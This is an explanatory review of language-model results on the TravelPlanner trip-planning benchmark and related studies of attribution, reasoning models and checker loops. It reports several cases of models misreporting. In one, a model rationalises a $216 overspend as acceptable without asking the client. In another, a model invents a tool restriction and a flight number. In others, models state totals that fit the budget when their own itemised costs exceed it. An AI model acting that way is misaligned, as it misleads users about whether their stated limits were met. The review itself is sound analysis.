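In one TravelPlanner case study, a model planned a three-day trip from Detroit to San Diego for one person with a $3,000 budget. It used the Reflexion method, so it could use a tool to price each day's plan. The three days came to $1,412, $721 and $1,114, or $3,247 in total. The model then chose a cheaper lunch on day three, which saved $9, and a cheaper breakfast, which saved $22. It then wrote that the flight and accommodation costs were fixed, added that a slight overspend "may be acceptable", and submitted the plan at $3,216.

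The model could have changed those costs, since the tool would have priced a new version of any day. Every TravelPlanner request also has at least one plan that fits the budget. Writing from left to right therefore can't fully explain this failure, because the model was able to go back and revise but did so only for meals. It also treated a firm limit as a rough target. A human travel agent might go $216 over budget too, but would probably ask the client first.

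An early mistake can persist in the same way while the model is gathering information. One request specified a trip for two from Syracuse to Georgia in March 2022. The model searched for flights in March 2023, found none, and kept using the wrong year. It then wrote that it couldn't look for other transport because nested tool calls were banned. The ban only stops the model from putting one tool call inside another, and the driving search was available throughout. The finished plan contains an invented flight, F1234567.

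*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in tool-using models, suggests a broader explanation. It compares TravelPlanner's results to the "compositionality gap", in which a model can do each part of a task separately but not the whole. The invented example has this structure, because three of the four combinations stay within budget and two respect the minimum stay, but only one does both. However, TravelPlanner never tests a constraint in isolation, and its pass rates for single constraints come from plans that had to meet all the constraints at once. The final pass rate would usually be lower than those rates anyway, because a plan fails if it breaks any one constraint. To measure a compositionality gap, researchers would have to give the same model the same trips with one constraint at a time.

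### How much the prompt influences the choice

Another possibility is that the relevant details are in the prompt but have little effect on what the model writes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, tested this by blanking out parts of the prompt and measuring how the model's output changed. The study has the same first author as TravelPlanner. For each part of the prompt *i* and each piece of the plan *j*, it defines an attribution score:

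S(i, j) = P(y_j | X, y_1 … y_{j−1}) − P(y_j | X̂_i, y_1 … y_{j−1})

Here X is the full prompt, X̂_i is the same prompt with part *i* blanked out, and y_1 … y_{j−1} is the plan before y_j. Each P is the probability that the model writes y_j next. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of naming hotel B with the price in the prompt and a 45% chance with the price blanked out, the price has a score of 0.15 for that choice. A score near zero means that blanking the text barely changed the probability, and a negative score means that the text made the choice less likely.

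Xie and colleagues used TravelPlanner in sole-planning mode and Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the planner moves blocks one at a time to build a required arrangement. In Blocksworld, they blanked out the prompt's descriptions of the rules, such as not picking up a block while holding another. In TravelPlanner, they blanked out attributes, such as price, of the items the model had chosen. On both tasks, they also measured the influence of the "question", which in TravelPlanner is the traveller's request.

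So in TravelPlanner, the study's "constraint score" measures the influence of the listings, not of the budget limit, which is part of the question.

The scores cover only meaningful words, such as the name of a hotel, and Xie and colleagues rescaled them to a maximum of 100 so that different models could be compared. Every constraint scored below 25. They then examined Llama3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, more closely and found that cuisine was the only attribute that had much effect on its travel plans. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4-Turbo met cuisine requirements more often than room requirements on medium requests, but not on hard ones.

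The scores are relative, because the rescaling divides each one by the largest absolute value along the relevant dimension. A score below 25 therefore doesn't mean that constraints made up less than a quarter of the decision. The study notes that the absolute size of the scores doesn't determine performance.

Blanking out text is an experiment on the prompt, so if the probability changes while everything else stays the same, the text had an effect. A score near zero is harder to interpret. In the invented example, suppose the planner has decided to drive and is about to choose hotel B. Blanking out B's price would probably not change a careful planner's choice, because the minimum stay already rules out hotel A. The price would get a low score even if the planner had checked it. A high score can also mislead, since a model that tended to choose expensive hotels would be very sensitive to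 price but bad at keeping to a budget.

The Blocksworld results show that these scores are only loosely related to success. Removing the rule descriptions cut Llama3.1-70B's success rate from 38.8% to 9.8%, so its success depended heavily on the rules despite the low constraint scores. Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, did slightly better without them, at 3.6% compared with 2.4%. That difference is about six puzzles in 500, so it only weakly supports the suggestion that rules distract weaker models.

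After training on solved Blocksworld puzzles, Qwen2-7B succeeded 45.4% of the time with or without the rules in the prompt. The rule text had little or even negative influence on the trained models. Blocksworld's rules never change, so the models could learn them in training and follow them without using the text. A model can't learn tomorrow's hotel prices this way, so the prompt text having little influence is a more serious problem for TravelPlanner's listings than for Blocksworld's rules.

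### Does the request fade as the plan grows?

Xie and colleagues also found that the question's influence shrinks on both tasks as the plan gets longer. Success rates fall too, and the researchers conclude that models lose track of the goal.

The formula may also explain part of this decline, because it blanks the question but leaves the plan so far in place. By the second night of a trip, that plan already includes the destination, the travel dates and the first night's hotel, and the model can often continue sensibly from those. The question's score would therefore drop somewhat even if the planner kept using the request throughout. The budget is an exception, because the first few days of an itinerary don't reveal the spending limit. A separate score for the budget figure would be a better test than one score for the whole request.

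These measurements cover only open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. OpenAI's interface didn't give the researchers enough control to compute scores for its models, including o1, which reached 15.6% on TravelPlanner. The method would also be hard to apply to a model that reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning already mentions that hotel B costs $120, blanking out the listing doesn't remove that figure from the reasoning, so the listing could get a low score even though the figure came from it.

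Bui and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about newer models. They hypothesize that search results and reasoning pile up until the model attends too little to the original budget, which they call "constraint drift." Their system plans each day in a separate, shorter context. It scored 8.67 percentage points higher than a planner that works through the days in order, with the same model, training and tools. But their system also includes a program that blocks any choice that would exceed the budget, repeat a venue or mix incompatible transport, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the shorter contexts.

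*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,150 requests for trips in China, also suggests that long reasoning interferes with following constraints. GPT-4o mini invented 3.9% of its attractions with a plain prompt and 8.8% with ReAct's longer reasoning. One group of requests keeps the trip the same and adds preferences in stages. With ReAct, the share of invented attractions rose from 2.0% to 17.9% after the first additions, then fell to 10.4% after more. The paper calls this cognitive overload and attributes it to reasoning that clutters the context. That explanation doesn't easily account for the fall at the last stage, because more preferences should have made the clutter worse.

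### What happens when models are told the rules

Some plans fail for the simpler reason that the plain TravelPlanner prompt doesn't list the commonsense rules. In the attribution study, Xie and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding notes to the prompt, which they call episodic memory. They compared several ways of producing the notes. In one version, the model wrote them after comparing its failed plans with a correct one, and in another, after reading why its plans had failed. In the "Reference" condition, people wrote the notes.

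The Reference condition for TravelPlanner has ten notes that cover most of the commonsense and hard constraints and recommend cheap options. The leaderboard rules ban such hints, so the researchers used them only for analysis.

The table shows results on the 180 validation requests in sole-planning mode. In each cell, the first figure is for the plain prompt and the second is for the prompt with notes. The study labels the second figures only as episodic memory updating, but it used the Reference notes for this strategy in its attribution analysis, so they are most likely the results for the human-written rules.

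| Model | All commonsense rules met | All hard constraints met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.1% → 41.7% | 31.1% → 27.2% | 7.8% → 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2% → 22.2% | 20.0% → 22.8% | 2.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 18.9% → 23.9% | 16.1% → 24.4% | 2.2% → 6.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 11.7% → 13.8% | 8.9% → 10.6% | 1.7% → 3.3% |

Across the four models, the number of fully correct plans rose from 25 to 41 out of 720. If these are indeed the Reference results, 679 plans failed even though the models had been given the rules, so not knowing the rules was a small part of the problem for these models. GPT-4o produced 19 more plans that met every commonsense rule but seven fewer that met every hard constraint, and only one more that was fully correct.

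The test measures more than the effect of missing knowledge. The advice to choose cheap options is a strategy that helps with staying within budget. Models also had to select the notes that seemed relevant, so they could leave out a rule they needed. And the prompt included a worked example whose plan matches the request, unlike the example in the original TravelPlanner prompt. If the plain runs kept the old example, some of the improvement may have come from the new one.

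Repeating a rule that is already in the prompt can help. In Blocksworld, the notes improved performance even though they only restated the prompt's rules. For Llama3.1-70B, the rule about taking a block off a stack had an attribution score of 0.0188 in the original description and 0.1954 in the notes. Some of the gain on TravelPlanner may also have come from emphasizing requirements already in the request.

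Unstated rules seem to matter more for newer systems. When Choi and colleagues told their Gemini-2.5-Pro system about two rules, its final pass rate rose by 15 points. The comparison with GPT-4o is rough, because the Gemini system also searches for information and checks its drafts. Still, a larger gain makes sense for a stronger system, because learning one more rule corrects a failed plan only if the rest of the plan is right, and a stronger system gets the rest right far more often.

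Xie and colleagues also trained models on the 45 human-made plans, a method they call parametric memory updating. GPT-4o's final pass rate rose from 7.8% to 25.0%. The share of its plans that met every commonsense rule rose from 31.1% to 68.9%, but the share that met every hard constraint rose only from 31.1% to 39.4%. They describe this as shortcut learning, in which a model picks up fixed patterns and remains weak on requirements that change from one request to the next.

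That explanation doesn't fully account for the minimum-stay rule, which is in the commonsense category but differs from hotel to hotel. At least 68.9% of the trained model's plans must have met it. The published scores don't show whether the model learned to read that line of the listing or learned a shortcut, such as favouring hotels with short minimums.

Adding notes to trained models lowered their scores, at least in Blocksworld. Llama3.1-8B fell from 48.4% to 36.8%, and Qwen2-7B from 45.4% to 43.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the repeated rules had become redundant and disrupted the models' choices.

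### Mixed-up entries and ignored reasoning

Some failed plans contain errors that look like slips. In the TravelPlanner case studies, a model with all the flight information in its prompt used the same flight number for the outward and return journeys. Xie and colleagues connect this to "lost in the middle", the finding that language models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt. They don't report where the correct flight appeared in the prompt, so the connection is a guess.

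Another plan was for three people travelling from Daytona Beach to Atlanta with a child under ten. The model booked two nights in a home that requires a three-night stay and doesn't accept children under ten. Both rules were in the listing. One would expect this error if listings had little influence on the choice, but the plan alone can't show whether the model overlooked the rules, misread them or gave priority to something else.

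In a third case, in Texarkana, the model chose Big City Bread Cafe for lunch on the first day and breakfast on the second. The unstated rule against repeats is a more likely reason than a long prompt, because the first mention of the cafe was only a few lines higher in the model's own plan.

Newer models make similar mistakes. Choi and colleagues show a plan from Gemini-2.5-Pro that leaves out lunch after a 9 a.m. arrival and sends the traveller to a restaurant in a different city. *VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark in which models plan from ordinary web pages, describes models finding details that don't match the constraints and putting them in the plan anyway instead of searching again. Both examples were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it is.

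Models can also act against their own written reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that, in runs with the Reflexion method, models wrote that they needed to save money and then seemed to pick items at random, including expensive ones. Methods that ask for more reasoning can therefore improve planning only if the model's choices follow that reasoning. In the Detroit case, though, the model did follow its reasoning, which was that it could go slightly over budget.

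### Totals that don't add up

The Detroit plan went over budget even though the model's sums were correct. In other cases, a model gets the sum wrong and reports that the plan is within budget. Chen and colleagues describe a plan by Gemini 2.0 Flash for a traveller with a limit of 3,000 RMB. The model gave a total of 2,930 RMB, but the items in its cost breakdown came to 5,420 RMB, including 4,000 RMB for flights.

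In a second case, GPT-4o was asked to plan a seven-day trip and to reason step by step. It left out days four to six and reported a cost of 4,200 RMB, exactly the traveller's budget. With a plain prompt, it produced a complete plan for 4,130 RMB.

Addition errors should put a total above the limit about as often as below it. Here, one false total is just under the limit and the other matches it exactly, which suggests that the models may have written a number that met the limit instead of calculating the total. Two hand-picked cases can't establish this, but comparing the stated totals with the limits across all the plans would be a simple check.

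Models often add up costs incorrectly, but these errors don't explain most of the overspending. Chen and colleagues measured each model's cost error as a share of the true total, and the share of plans that stayed within budget. "Plain" in the table means the model wrote the plan directly.

| Model and method | Cost error | Plans within budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain | 27.9% | 17.0% |
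| GPT-4o, plain | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, plain | 12.6% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, ReAct | 10.4% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5-chat, plain | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain | 6.9% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | 10.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Code, with tools | 4.1% | 57.0% |

With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated costs about twice as accurately as GPT-4o but stayed within budget less often. When it reasoned step by step, its calculations got worse and its budget compliance improved, because it chose cheaper trips. Its average spending on lodging, for example, fell by a fifth. (The main text of *TravelEval* puts budget compliance below 40% throughout, but the supplementary results include the higher figures for DeepSeek and Claude.)

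The clearest evidence comes from tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool-using system, on about 250 requests. Its cost error was 4.5% on medium requests and 3.8% on hard ones, but the share of plans within budget fell from 81.0% to 28.0%. Its arithmetic was no worse on hard requests, so something else must have caused the drop. Hard requests include more preferences, and 30% of these requests have deliberately tight budgets.

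Some of those requests may have no plan that satisfies both the budget and the preferences. A program that Chen and colleagues wrote for comparison stayed within budget on 92.2% of all requests, but it did so by giving up preferences until the plan was cheap enough. A calculator would make a model's stated total more trustworthy, but the model would still have to decide what to give up when the total is too high.

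## Whether reasoning models do better

A reasoning model writes long intermediate work before it answers, so it can try a choice and drop it without putting it in the itinerary. In the invented $600 trip, it could find that neither hotel works with the flight and switch to driving before it starts writing the plan. If writing from left to right causes most budget failures, as the TravelPlanner paper proposes, reasoning models should keep to budgets much better than earlier models.

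They do. But they have improved far less on the commonsense rules, and these now account for most of their failures.

### Scores without a checker or solver

The table below leaves out any system in which a program checked the drafts or searched for the plan. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* reports the score for OpenAI's o1-preview, and the attribution study by Xie and colleagues reports the score for o1. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested o3 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in *Planner-R1*. The table includes GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, which don't reason at length before answering, for comparison.

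| Model | Mode | Requests | Prompt and tools | All hard constraints met | All commonsense rules met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Sole-planning | Validation (180) | Plain prompt | 22.2% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sole-planning | Validation (180) | Plain prompt | 31.1% | 31.1% | 7.8% |
| o1-preview | Sole-planning | Validation (180) | Plain prompt | 37.8% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
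| o1 | Sole-planning | Validation (180) | Plain prompt | – | – | 15.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Sole-planning | Test (1,000) | Plain prompt | 23.1% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Two-stage | Test (1,000) | Search tools and notebook | 5.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| o3 | Two-stage | Test (1,000) | Search tools and calculator | 48.0% | 14.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | Two-stage | Test (1,000) | Search tools and calculator | 71.1% | 23.4% | 21.2% |

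o3's lower score does not by itself show that OpenAI's reasoning models got worse after o1, because o1 received the cities and listings while o3 had to find them. The GPT-4-Turbo rows show how much that difference can lower scores.

The two-stage rows also differ in the tools the models used. Zhu and colleagues added a calculator and removed the notebook, so search results stayed in the model's context. GPT-4-Turbo had often failed to save the flights and drives it found, a mistake that is impossible in the new setup. Some of the rise from 0.6% to 21.2% therefore probably comes from better tools, but the results include no GPT-4-Turbo run with those tools, so we can't tell how much.

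The best-controlled comparison in the table is between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about four months apart. With the same tools, requests and effort setting, GPT-5 produced 212 correct plans and o3 produced 113. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, another reasoning model, did about as well as GPT-5 in the ATLAS study by Choi and colleagues. Its results with ReAct and search tools work out at about 23% on the validation set, although it could make up to 120 tool calls per request.

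### What o1-preview gained

The scores of 10.0% and 15.6% may both belong to o1-preview, the early version of o1 released by OpenAI in September 2024. Xie and colleagues write "o1" in their text, but their list of model versions contains only o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. On 180 requests, the scores amount to 18 and 28 correct plans. The ten-plan gap could be due to chance, or to the prompt if the o1 run used the attribution study's better worked example.

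In each study, the reasoning model produced about twice as many correct plans as the ordinary model. It produced 18 to GPT-4-Turbo's 8 in one study and 28 to GPT-4o's 14 in the other.

o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4-Turbo came entirely from meeting the traveller's stated requirements more often. It met all of them in 68 plans, compared with 40 for GPT-4-Turbo. It met all the commonsense rules in 27 plans, compared with 31 for GPT-4-Turbo, a difference small enough to be noise.

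o1-preview met fewer individual hard constraints than GPT-4-Turbo, even though more of its plans met all of their hard constraints. According to the rates in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, o1-preview met 176 of the 420 hard constraints in the validation requests (41.9%), and GPT-4-Turbo met 198 (47.1%).

Both results make sense if o1-preview's plans tended to pass either all their hard-constraint checks or none, which would happen if one missing or invented entry made a plan fail all of them. So o1-preview may have handled requirements such as budgets and room rules better than 37.8% suggests, and many of its failures may have come from incomplete plans or wrong names. The published figures can't confirm this because they pool the eight commonsense checks.

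### Where GPT-5's plans fail

By September 2025, the stated requirements were no longer the main obstacle. Subtracting the final pass rate from the other two rates in the first table shows how the failures overlap. The figures below are for the 1,000 test requests.

| Outcome | GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning | o3, two-stage | GPT-5, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every constraint | 4.4% | 11.3% | 21.2% |
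| Met every hard constraint but broke a commonsense rule | 18.7% | 36.7% | 49.9% |
| Met every commonsense rule but broke a hard constraint | 10.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Failed on both | 66.1% | 49.0% | 26.7% |

Half of GPT-5's plans met every hard constraint in the request but failed on commonsense constraints. Fixing every commonsense failure, with nothing else changed, would raise GPT-5's final pass rate from 21.2% to 71.1%, but GPT-4-Turbo's only from 4.4% to 23.1%. Fixing GPT-5's hard-constraint failures instead would add just 2.2 points.

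GPT-5's budget result is the best evidence that reasoning models can handle a constraint that depends on many choices. Every request has a budget, so GPT-5 must have kept to it in at least 71.1% of its plans, and it had to find the prices itself. GPT-4-Turbo kept to the budget in only 25 to 37% of its plans, even with all the prices in its prompt. The calculator may have helped GPT-5, although in the Detroit case a model added up the costs correctly and still overspent.

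GPT-5 passed 81.0% of the individual commonsense checks, almost the same as GPT-4-Turbo's 80.6% in sole-planning mode. This is still some progress, because GPT-4-Turbo was given the information in that mode and passed only 63.3% when it had to search. But GPT-5's 766 failed plans failed about 1,520 checks, an average of two each, so fixing its most common error would leave many of those plans with another error.

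As with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the 499 plans that met every hard constraint but still failed probably did so because they broke one of the six commonsense rules that don't concern missing or invented entries.

### Poor planning or unknown rules

GPT-5 may have planned badly, or it may not have been told what would count as a mistake. Zhu and colleagues followed the leaderboard's ban on hints, and the system prompt they published for their own trained models lists none of the eight rules.

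The paper describes GPT-5's recurring errors but doesn't count them. One is choosing the same restaurant twice, which a typical request doesn't forbid. Another is skipping a required meal. The output format in the printed prompt calls for a dash "if no lunch is planned", so if GPT-5 received the same format, there was some reason to treat lunch as optional.

GPT-5 also made errors that a planner could spot without knowing the benchmark's rules. It sometimes booked fewer nights than a hotel's minimum, although the listing gives that number. It also invented hotels and left travellers without a way home. So not all of the 499 plans failed on a technicality, and some may contain bookings that a hotel would refuse.

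Zhu and colleagues think the untrained models failed mainly at ordering tool calls and keeping track of constraints. This fits the missed minimum stays, but it fits GPT-5's record on hard constraints less well. GPT-5 stayed within budget and met every other stated requirement in 71.1% of its plans, which a model that couldn't keep track of constraints would struggle to do.

Researchers could test the two explanations by running GPT-5 again with the eight rules in the prompt and everything else unchanged. If GPT-5 failed mainly because it lacked the rules, the share of plans that meet all eight should rise from 23.4% to near the 71.1% it achieved on hard constraints, whereas the share should hardly change if the main problem was poor planning.

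Putting a rule in the prompt also draws attention to it, so a rise wouldn't prove that the model had lacked knowledge of the rule. It could help to ask GPT-5, in a separate conversation, what a sensible itinerary should avoid. If it regularly mentions repeated restaurants but still repeats them in its plans, it has that knowledge but fails to apply it. Separate pass rates for each of the eight rules would also help, since the listings include the minimum stay but not the ban on repeated restaurants.

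The existing evidence comes from other models and is mixed. Notes on the rules barely helped GPT-4o, but information about just two rules helped the Gemini-2.5-Pro system a lot. o1-preview reached 65% when external critics checked its plans, up from 10.0% without them. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using the benchmark's scores as the reward. After training, 69.0% of its plans met every commonsense rule, but only 46.2% met every hard constraint.

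After training, the small model Qwen3-8B was much better than GPT-5 at following the unstated commonsense rules and much worse at meeting the stated requirements. This is particularly hard to explain if the commonsense rules require exceptional planning ability. Qwen3-8B most likely did better on them because it had learned what the program rewards. Training can also improve planning in general, so the comparison doesn't show how many of GPT-5's failures came from not knowing the rules, but a substantial share probably did.

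### Turning reasoning on and off

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4-Turbo in much more than the length of its reasoning, so its higher score doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning. A better test would be to run the same model with reasoning on and off.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that can be switched on or off. Zhu and colleagues tried it in pilot runs and found no gain on the task, but they give no figures, and the result is weak evidence against reasoning. In their main test, without further training, Qwen3-8B delivered no plans, while Qwen3-32B delivered plans for 41.9% of requests and got six right out of 1,000. If the pilots used these same models, better planning would have been hard to detect because the models so often failed to finish. The setup also capped output at 30,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and long reasoning uses up that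 allowance.

Prompting an ordinary model to reason in its answer is a weaker test of whether reasoning helps. In *Mem2Evolve*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on TravelPlanner with GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers without the long reasoning, and found almost no difference. The model scored 38.68% with a direct prompt, 39.51% when told to reason step by step, and 39.13% with ReAct.

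These scores of about 39% probably don't measure the same thing as GPT-5's 21.2%. The results table labels them "Pass@1", which normally means the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. But a score of 38.68% would be 69.6 plans on the validation set or 386.8 on the test set. Neither is a whole number, so the score can't be the final pass rate from a single run on either set. It may be an average over several runs or several measures. The three prompts can still be compared if Cheng and colleagues scored them all the same way.

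The distinction between versions of GPT-5 also matters for the Chinese travel benchmark *TravelEval*. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5-chat, so their results are weak evidence about reasoning models. They found only marginal gains over GPT-4o on a few measures, and concluded that newer models were giving diminishing returns.

The clearest comparison of reasoning effort comes from *PlanningBench* (2026), which uses a different set of planning tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed every check on 58.09% of tasks at medium effort and 63.17% at its highest setting. The gain is modest, and the comparison doesn't show how the model would do without reasoning.

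Reasoning also takes time. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* left o1-preview out of its two-stage tests because the model took so long to run. The delay is worse in two-stage mode because the model may reason again before each search, and one itinerary can take dozens of searches. Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen3's thinking mode off partly because of limits on memory and context length. Without running times or token counts for each plan, we can't tell how much time or computation o1-preview's ten extra correct plans required.

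### Models released in 2026

GPT-5's score of 21.2% dates from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so it is a poor guide to how well the best current models would do. A brief search in October 2026 found no TravelPlanner scores for GPT-5.4 or later, Claude Opus 4.6 or later, or the larger Gemini 3 models.

The few scores for 2026 models come from less capable systems, such as Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. For the latter, the results of Jeong and colleagues vary with the prompting method:

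| Method | All hard constraints met | All commonsense rules met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.7% | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Reflexion | 55.6% | 26.7% | 12.8% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 56.7% | 26.1% | 13.3% |

With every method, this small model met the stated requirements (the hard constraints) at least twice as often as the commonsense rules, and GPT-5's results show the same imbalance. Its hard-constraint scores are also far above GPT-4-Turbo's 22 to 23%. Both models were probably tested in the same mode, sole-planning.

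The Plan-and-Solve prompt, which asks the model to work out an approach before carrying it out, scored nearly twice as high as ReAct. Formatting may explain some of the difference, since Jeong and colleagues report that 12 to 18% of the outputs from these three methods were malformed. Changing the prompt can make about as much difference as moving from GPT-4-Turbo to o1-preview, so small gaps between models in different studies are very weak evidence that one model plans better than another.

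### Steady improvement or a lasting shortfall

On an optimistic reading, unaided models are improving quickly. The best two-stage score on the test set rose from 0.6% in early 2024 to 21.2% in September 2025, and GPT-5 nearly doubled o3's score with the same tools. The share of plans that met every stated requirement rose from 5.5% to 71.1%. Many of the remaining failures involve rules that a model may not know, and some of these rules are debatable. Newer models could score much higher by guessing the rules better, even if they don't plan any better.

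On a pessimistic reading, models still can't reliably get every part of a plan right at once. GPT-5 failed 79% of the test requests. More reasoning effort doesn't remove the problem in *PlanningBench*, where GPT-5.4 at its highest setting passed 92.35% of the checks on average but still failed at least one on more than a third of tasks.

As with TravelPlanner's micro and macro rates, a gap of this size is weak evidence that models have particular trouble combining constraints. With six independent checks per task, a model that passed 92.35% of individual checks would pass every check on only about 62% of tasks. The cause makes no difference to the user, since one unusable hotel booking can spoil a trip.

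The evidence that reasoning models do better is much stronger for the requirements travellers state than for the commonsense rules. GPT-5 usually met all of the stated requirements at once, including the budget, which earlier models often failed to meet. It is still unclear whether reasoning models do better on the commonsense rules, because longer reasoning can't reliably reveal a rule that appears in neither the request nor the data.

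## Checking a draft plan and sending it back for revision

A model can learn about a rule it didn't know if a checker reports that its draft broke the rule. The checker can be a program or a second model, and developers connect it to the planner in a loop:

1. The model drafts a complete plan.
2. The checker tests the draft against a set of constraints.
3. If the draft breaks any of them, the system adds a written list of the violations to the prompt.
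4. The model revises the plan, and the checker tests it again.
5. The loop stops when a draft passes every check or when the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

In the invented $600 trip, suppose the model's first draft combines the flight with hotel A. The checker reports that hotel A requires three nights. The model switches to hotel B, and the checker reports that the trip now costs $670. Both reports are correct, but neither identifies the flight as the choice that has to change. If the prompt no longer contains the first report, the model may go back to hotel A and repeat the cycle until it reaches the limit.

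### LLM-Modulo

Researchers at Arizona State University proposed such a loop, called LLM-Modulo, in 2024. They argue that language models can't plan reliably but are good at suggesting plans, so other software should decide which suggestions to accept. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to TravelPlanner in sole-planning mode.

One system turns the benchmark's own constraints into checkers, called critics. A format critic runs first and checks that a program can read the plan and that no field is missing. The other critics then test the commonsense rules and the hard constraints. Each critic returns a yes-or-no verdict and, if it finds a problem, a message describing it. The system adds these messages to the original prompt and has the model write a new plan, for up to 10 rounds.

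*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A traveller starting from Washington wants to spend three days in Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The model books the "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The critics report that this lodging breaks the minimum-nights rule and that the breakfast on day three is invalid or not in the data. The next prompt contains the request, the listings, the failed plan and the two reported errors.

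The table shows final pass rates on the 180 validation requests. The GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo results come from the earlier paper and the rest from the later one.

| Model | One attempt | LLM-Modulo, up to 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 correct plans to 45, and from none to 12 on the 60 requests with the most constraints. Later work also attributes o1-preview's 65% with external critics to LLM-Modulo. Neither of these papers tested o1-preview, so that run may have used different critics or a different limit.

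These are large gains, but every model in the table still failed on at least three-quarters of the requests after up to ten exact reports of what was wrong. Not knowing the rules can't be the main reason for those failures. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo runs, the budget and room-type critics were among those that rejected plans most often, and travellers state both requirements in the request.

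One cause seems to be that models return to options the critics have already rejected. In the basic version, the prompt includes only the latest failed plan, so a model has no record of hotels rejected in the rounds before that. Gundawar and colleagues tried deleting a lodging from the listings once a critic had rejected it for its room type, house rules or minimum stay. GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, or from 38 plans to 65. The loop without deletions had scored 23.9% in the main experiment, a difference of about five plans, so the gain of 27 is well beyond the variation between those runs. GPT-4o mini hardly benefited, going from 12.2% to 12.7%.

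The content of the feedback also matters. On a separate task, finding a meeting time that suits everyone, GPT-4o mini did about as well when told only the first problem as when given the full list, but it did worse when told only that the time didn't work.

Gundawar and colleagues stress that LLM-Modulo guarantees that every plan it outputs has passed all the critics. This holds only if the system withholds the plans that fail. In the earlier paper, GPT-4-Turbo had a delivery rate of 100% and a final pass rate of 20.6%, so the scored output included plans that the critics had rejected. Withholding those plans would have left about four in five requests without a plan.

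### Mind Evolution

LLM-Modulo revises one plan at a time and stops after ten rounds. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a Google DeepMind method that works on many plans at once and allows far more attempts. The researchers tested it in sole-planning mode, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models they used.

Mind Evolution is a genetic algorithm, a type of search that keeps a population of candidates and combines the better ones to make new ones. It needs a program that can score any plan, so Lee and colleagues adapted TravelPlanner's scoring code. Their version gives a perfect plan a score of zero, subtracts points for violations and describes each violation in words.

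The model first writes five plans and revises each three times, which gives a population of 20. For each revision, it acts as a critic, reading the plan and the reported violations and suggesting repairs, and then as an author, writing a new plan. In later generations, the program picks up to five "parent" plans for the model to improve on together. It favours high-scoring plans but sometimes picks a weaker one for variety, and about one conversation in six starts with no parents. For example, the model can combine the affordable hotels from a parent that repeats a restaurant with the good meals from one that costs too much.

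Four such populations, called islands, develop separately so that they don't all converge on the same flawed plan. After each generation on an island, the system copies its five best plans to the next island. Every third generation, it also replaces the plans on the two weakest islands with strong ones from elsewhere. The search ends when a plan passes every check or after ten generations, so the model may write up to 800 plans (10 generations × 4 islands × 5 conversations × 4 plans).

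Lee and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of using the same evaluator. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes up to 800 independent plans, and the system stops as soon as one passes. In sequential revision, it writes ten plans and revises each one up to 80 times. The table covers the 180 validation requests. Calls and costs are averages per request, with costs at October 2024 prices. Every row except o1-preview uses Gemini 1.5 Flash.

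| Method | Correct plans | Final pass rate | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10 | 5.6% | 1 | $0.001 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 21 | 11.7% | 1 | $0.60 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 55.6% | 472 | $0.47 |
| Sequential revision | 149 | 82.8% | 280 | $2.75 |
| Mind Evolution | 172 | 95.6% | 174 | $0.29 |

Mind Evolution solved 72 more requests than best-of-N, with about a third of the calls and about 60% of the cost. It also cost half as much as a single attempt by o1-preview. Sequential revision was expensive because its prompts averaged about 127,000 tokens per call, compared with 18,000 for Mind Evolution.

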